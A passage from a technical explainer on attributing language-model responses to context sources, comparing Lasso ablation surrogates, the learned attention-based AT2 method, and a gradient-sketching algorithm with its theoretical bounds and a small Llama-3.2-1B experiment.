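Ablations can't exploit most of the theoretical gain from adaptive sensing. Adaptive sensing improves its measurements by concentrating a fixed amount of energy on the entries that matter. *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014) notes that this improvement disappears if each entry of a measurement has its own power limit. Masks appear to have such a limit, because a mask can only keep or remove a source, and keeping the other sources doesn't make that removal stronger.

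In another respect, this theory is probably too pessimistic about ablations, because it assumes the noise is external and stays the same whichever entries the user measures. The noise in a surrogate is mostly misfit from interactions between sources that vary from mask to mask. If the user holds the irrelevant sources fixed, their contribution to the misfit disappears. Leave-one-out holds every source fixed except one, so it has no misfit.

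### Paying once for many responses

A Lasso fit applies to one context and one set of sources, so every new context needs new ablations. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead uses ablations to learn which of a model's attention heads reveal influence. An attention head is a component that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. AT2 gives source j the score

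$$\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(j),$$

where a_ℓh(j) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to source j, averaged over the response's tokens, and θ_ℓh is that head's learned coefficient. AT2 starts with equal coefficients, as in the average-attention baseline, and adjusts them so that the summed scores of the kept sources correlate as closely as possible with the logits under random half masks.

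Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 forward passes in total. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. The training cost is recovered after the following number of responses:

| Ablations per response with the Lasso | Responses before AT2 needs less computation |
|---|---|
| 32 | 2,030 |
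| 64 | 1,010 |
| 128 | 500 |
| 256 | 250 |

The table counts each response once, however many sentences it contains, because a surrogate can also reuse its ablations for all of them. Random masks or leave-one-out are better for someone checking a dozen answers. A service that attributes thousands of answers a day from one model would almost immediately save more compute than the training used, but it has to repeat the training for each new model.

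Training on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training on the target task. Coefficients trained with single tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences. This suggests that one training run can be reused for many kinds of text, which makes it easier to make up for the compute spent on training.

Unlike Lasso weights, AT2's scores don't measure how much each source changes the odds of the response. AT2 is trained to maximize a correlation, which stays the same when every score doubles, so training doesn't fix the scale of the scores. AT2 also needs the model's attention weights or hidden states, whereas a Lasso needs only the probability of the response under each mask.

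### Sketching the gradient

Liaw and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out effects together from the model's derivatives. For a given accuracy and failure probability, their bound on the number of calls does not grow with d.

The method requires sources that can be partly removed. Let w_j run from 0, where source j is fully present, to 1, where it is gone. Liaw and colleagues implement this by multiplying the source's weight in the attention calculation by 1 − w_j. Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the response, and let φ(e_j) be its value when source j alone is gone. Expanding φ around the full context gives

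$$\varphi(e_j)=\varphi(0)+\partial_j\varphi(0)+T^{(2)}_{jj}+T^{(3)}_{jjj}+\cdots ,$$

where T^(r) is the array of rth-order Taylor coefficients. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, provides the first-order terms for all sources at once, for a small multiple of the cost of a forward pass. If the log-probability changed in a straight line as a source faded out, nothing more would be necessary. The difficulty is the higher-order terms, because computing every entry of T^(r) soon becomes impractical.

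#### The stability assumption

The assumption that makes these terms manageable is stability. It requires, for every order r and every B > 0,

$$\lVert T^{(r)}\rVert_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r},$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The accuracy guarantee uses B = 4 and needs α(4) to be finite. The permitted size is then α(4)/16 at second order, α(4)/64 at third and α(4)/256 at fourth, so a few orders are enough.

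The assumption plays a similar role to sparsity. It limits the sum of the higher-order terms over all sources, so only a limited number of sources can have large ones, however long the context is. Any number of sources can still have large first-order terms, which the gradient gives exactly.

A simple calculation suggests that stability might fail when a source receives more than a quarter of one head's attention. Suppose the source's share is a, and fading it out by a fraction w changes nothing else. Its share becomes a(1 − w)/(1 − aw), whose Taylor coefficients in w shrink by a factor of a at each order. They shrink as fast as 4^(−r) only if a is at most a quarter, and a decisive source may well receive more than that from some heads.

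#### How the sketches work

The algorithm estimates the higher-order terms by differentiating the gradient in random directions. At second order, the user draws a vector g of random complex numbers, computes T^(2)g, and multiplies entry j by the complex conjugate of g_j:

$$(T^{(2)}g)_j\,\bar g_j=T^{(2)}_{jj}|g_j|^2+\sum_{l\ne j}T^{(2)}_{jl}\,g_l\,\bar g_j .$$

The first term averages to T^(2)_jj and the second to zero. The crude estimate from random masks combines signal and leakage in the same way. One such sketch gives an estimate for every source at once, and forward differentiation extends it to several orders.

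The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the log-probability of the response and its gradient for the full context.
2. Differentiate the gradient along m random directions, up to a chosen order.
3. For each source and order, drop the most extreme readings and average the rest. Use the same sketches to estimate how noisy each source's result is.
4. Remove the K sources with the noisiest estimates one at a time, which gives their exact effects, and use the sketches for all the others.

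Liaw and colleagues prove that, for a fixed probability of failure, the total number of calls is at most on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon},$$

or d if that is smaller. Every estimate is then within ε·α(4) of the true value. A more direct adaptation of an earlier method for training data would need on the order of log(d)/ε² calls, ignoring smaller factors.

They also prove a matching lower bound for functions of the form wᵀAw, whose leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of A. Each call reveals at most a constant number of products of A with a vector, and too few products leave much of the diagonal undetermined. The bound covers methods that request values, gradients and higher derivatives, even adaptively, but not methods that inspect the model's internal calculations.

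#### From the rate to a budget

The proof states how many sketches and exact removals the algorithm should use. With N = log₄(1/ε) and a failure probability δ, the numbers are

$$m=\frac{256}{\varepsilon\sqrt N}\bigl(N+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr),\qquad K=\frac{16\sqrt N}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = δ = 0.01, this gives about 111,000 sketches and 2,900 exact removals, or about 114,000 calls in total. If the context has fewer sources than that, the algorithm removes each source once, so it saves no calls over leave-one-out. Even the largest ε that the proof allows, 1/16, requires about 19,500 calls.

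The lower bound is just as loose. At ε = 0.01, its explicit constant guarantees only that a method needs more than 0.015 queries. The two bounds agree on how the number of calls grows, but they, like the k log d theory, are almost no help in predicting whether a real document needs ten calls or ten thousand.

A sketch also takes more computation than an ablation, because it involves a gradient, higher derivatives and complex arithmetic. It requires access to the model's weights. Like leave-one-out, the algorithm misses repeated facts.

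#### The experiment

Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, using the twelve news items described earlier. They ranked the items by gradient size, computed the exact effect of removing the top one (the seventh, which contains the answer), and used sketches for the other eleven. They ran 128 trials with eight sketches each, and dropped the highest and lowest of the eight readings before taking each average.

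The estimated sizes of the Taylor coefficients fell over the four measured orders. This is consistent with stability but doesn't establish the rate of decay at higher orders. The test also kept the seventh item in the prompt throughout, so it provides no evidence about stability for the source that mattered most. With the same number of sketches, differentiating the gradient gave less variable estimates than differentiating the log-probability directly, as expected from the theory.

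Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal, and intended as a proof of concept", and acknowledge that removing each of the twelve items directly may be faster. The experiments used eight sketches, far fewer than the proof requires, so the method could need much less computation in practice than the guarantee implies. Testing this would require running it on contexts with hundreds or thousands of sources, where leave-one-out takes a lot of computation.
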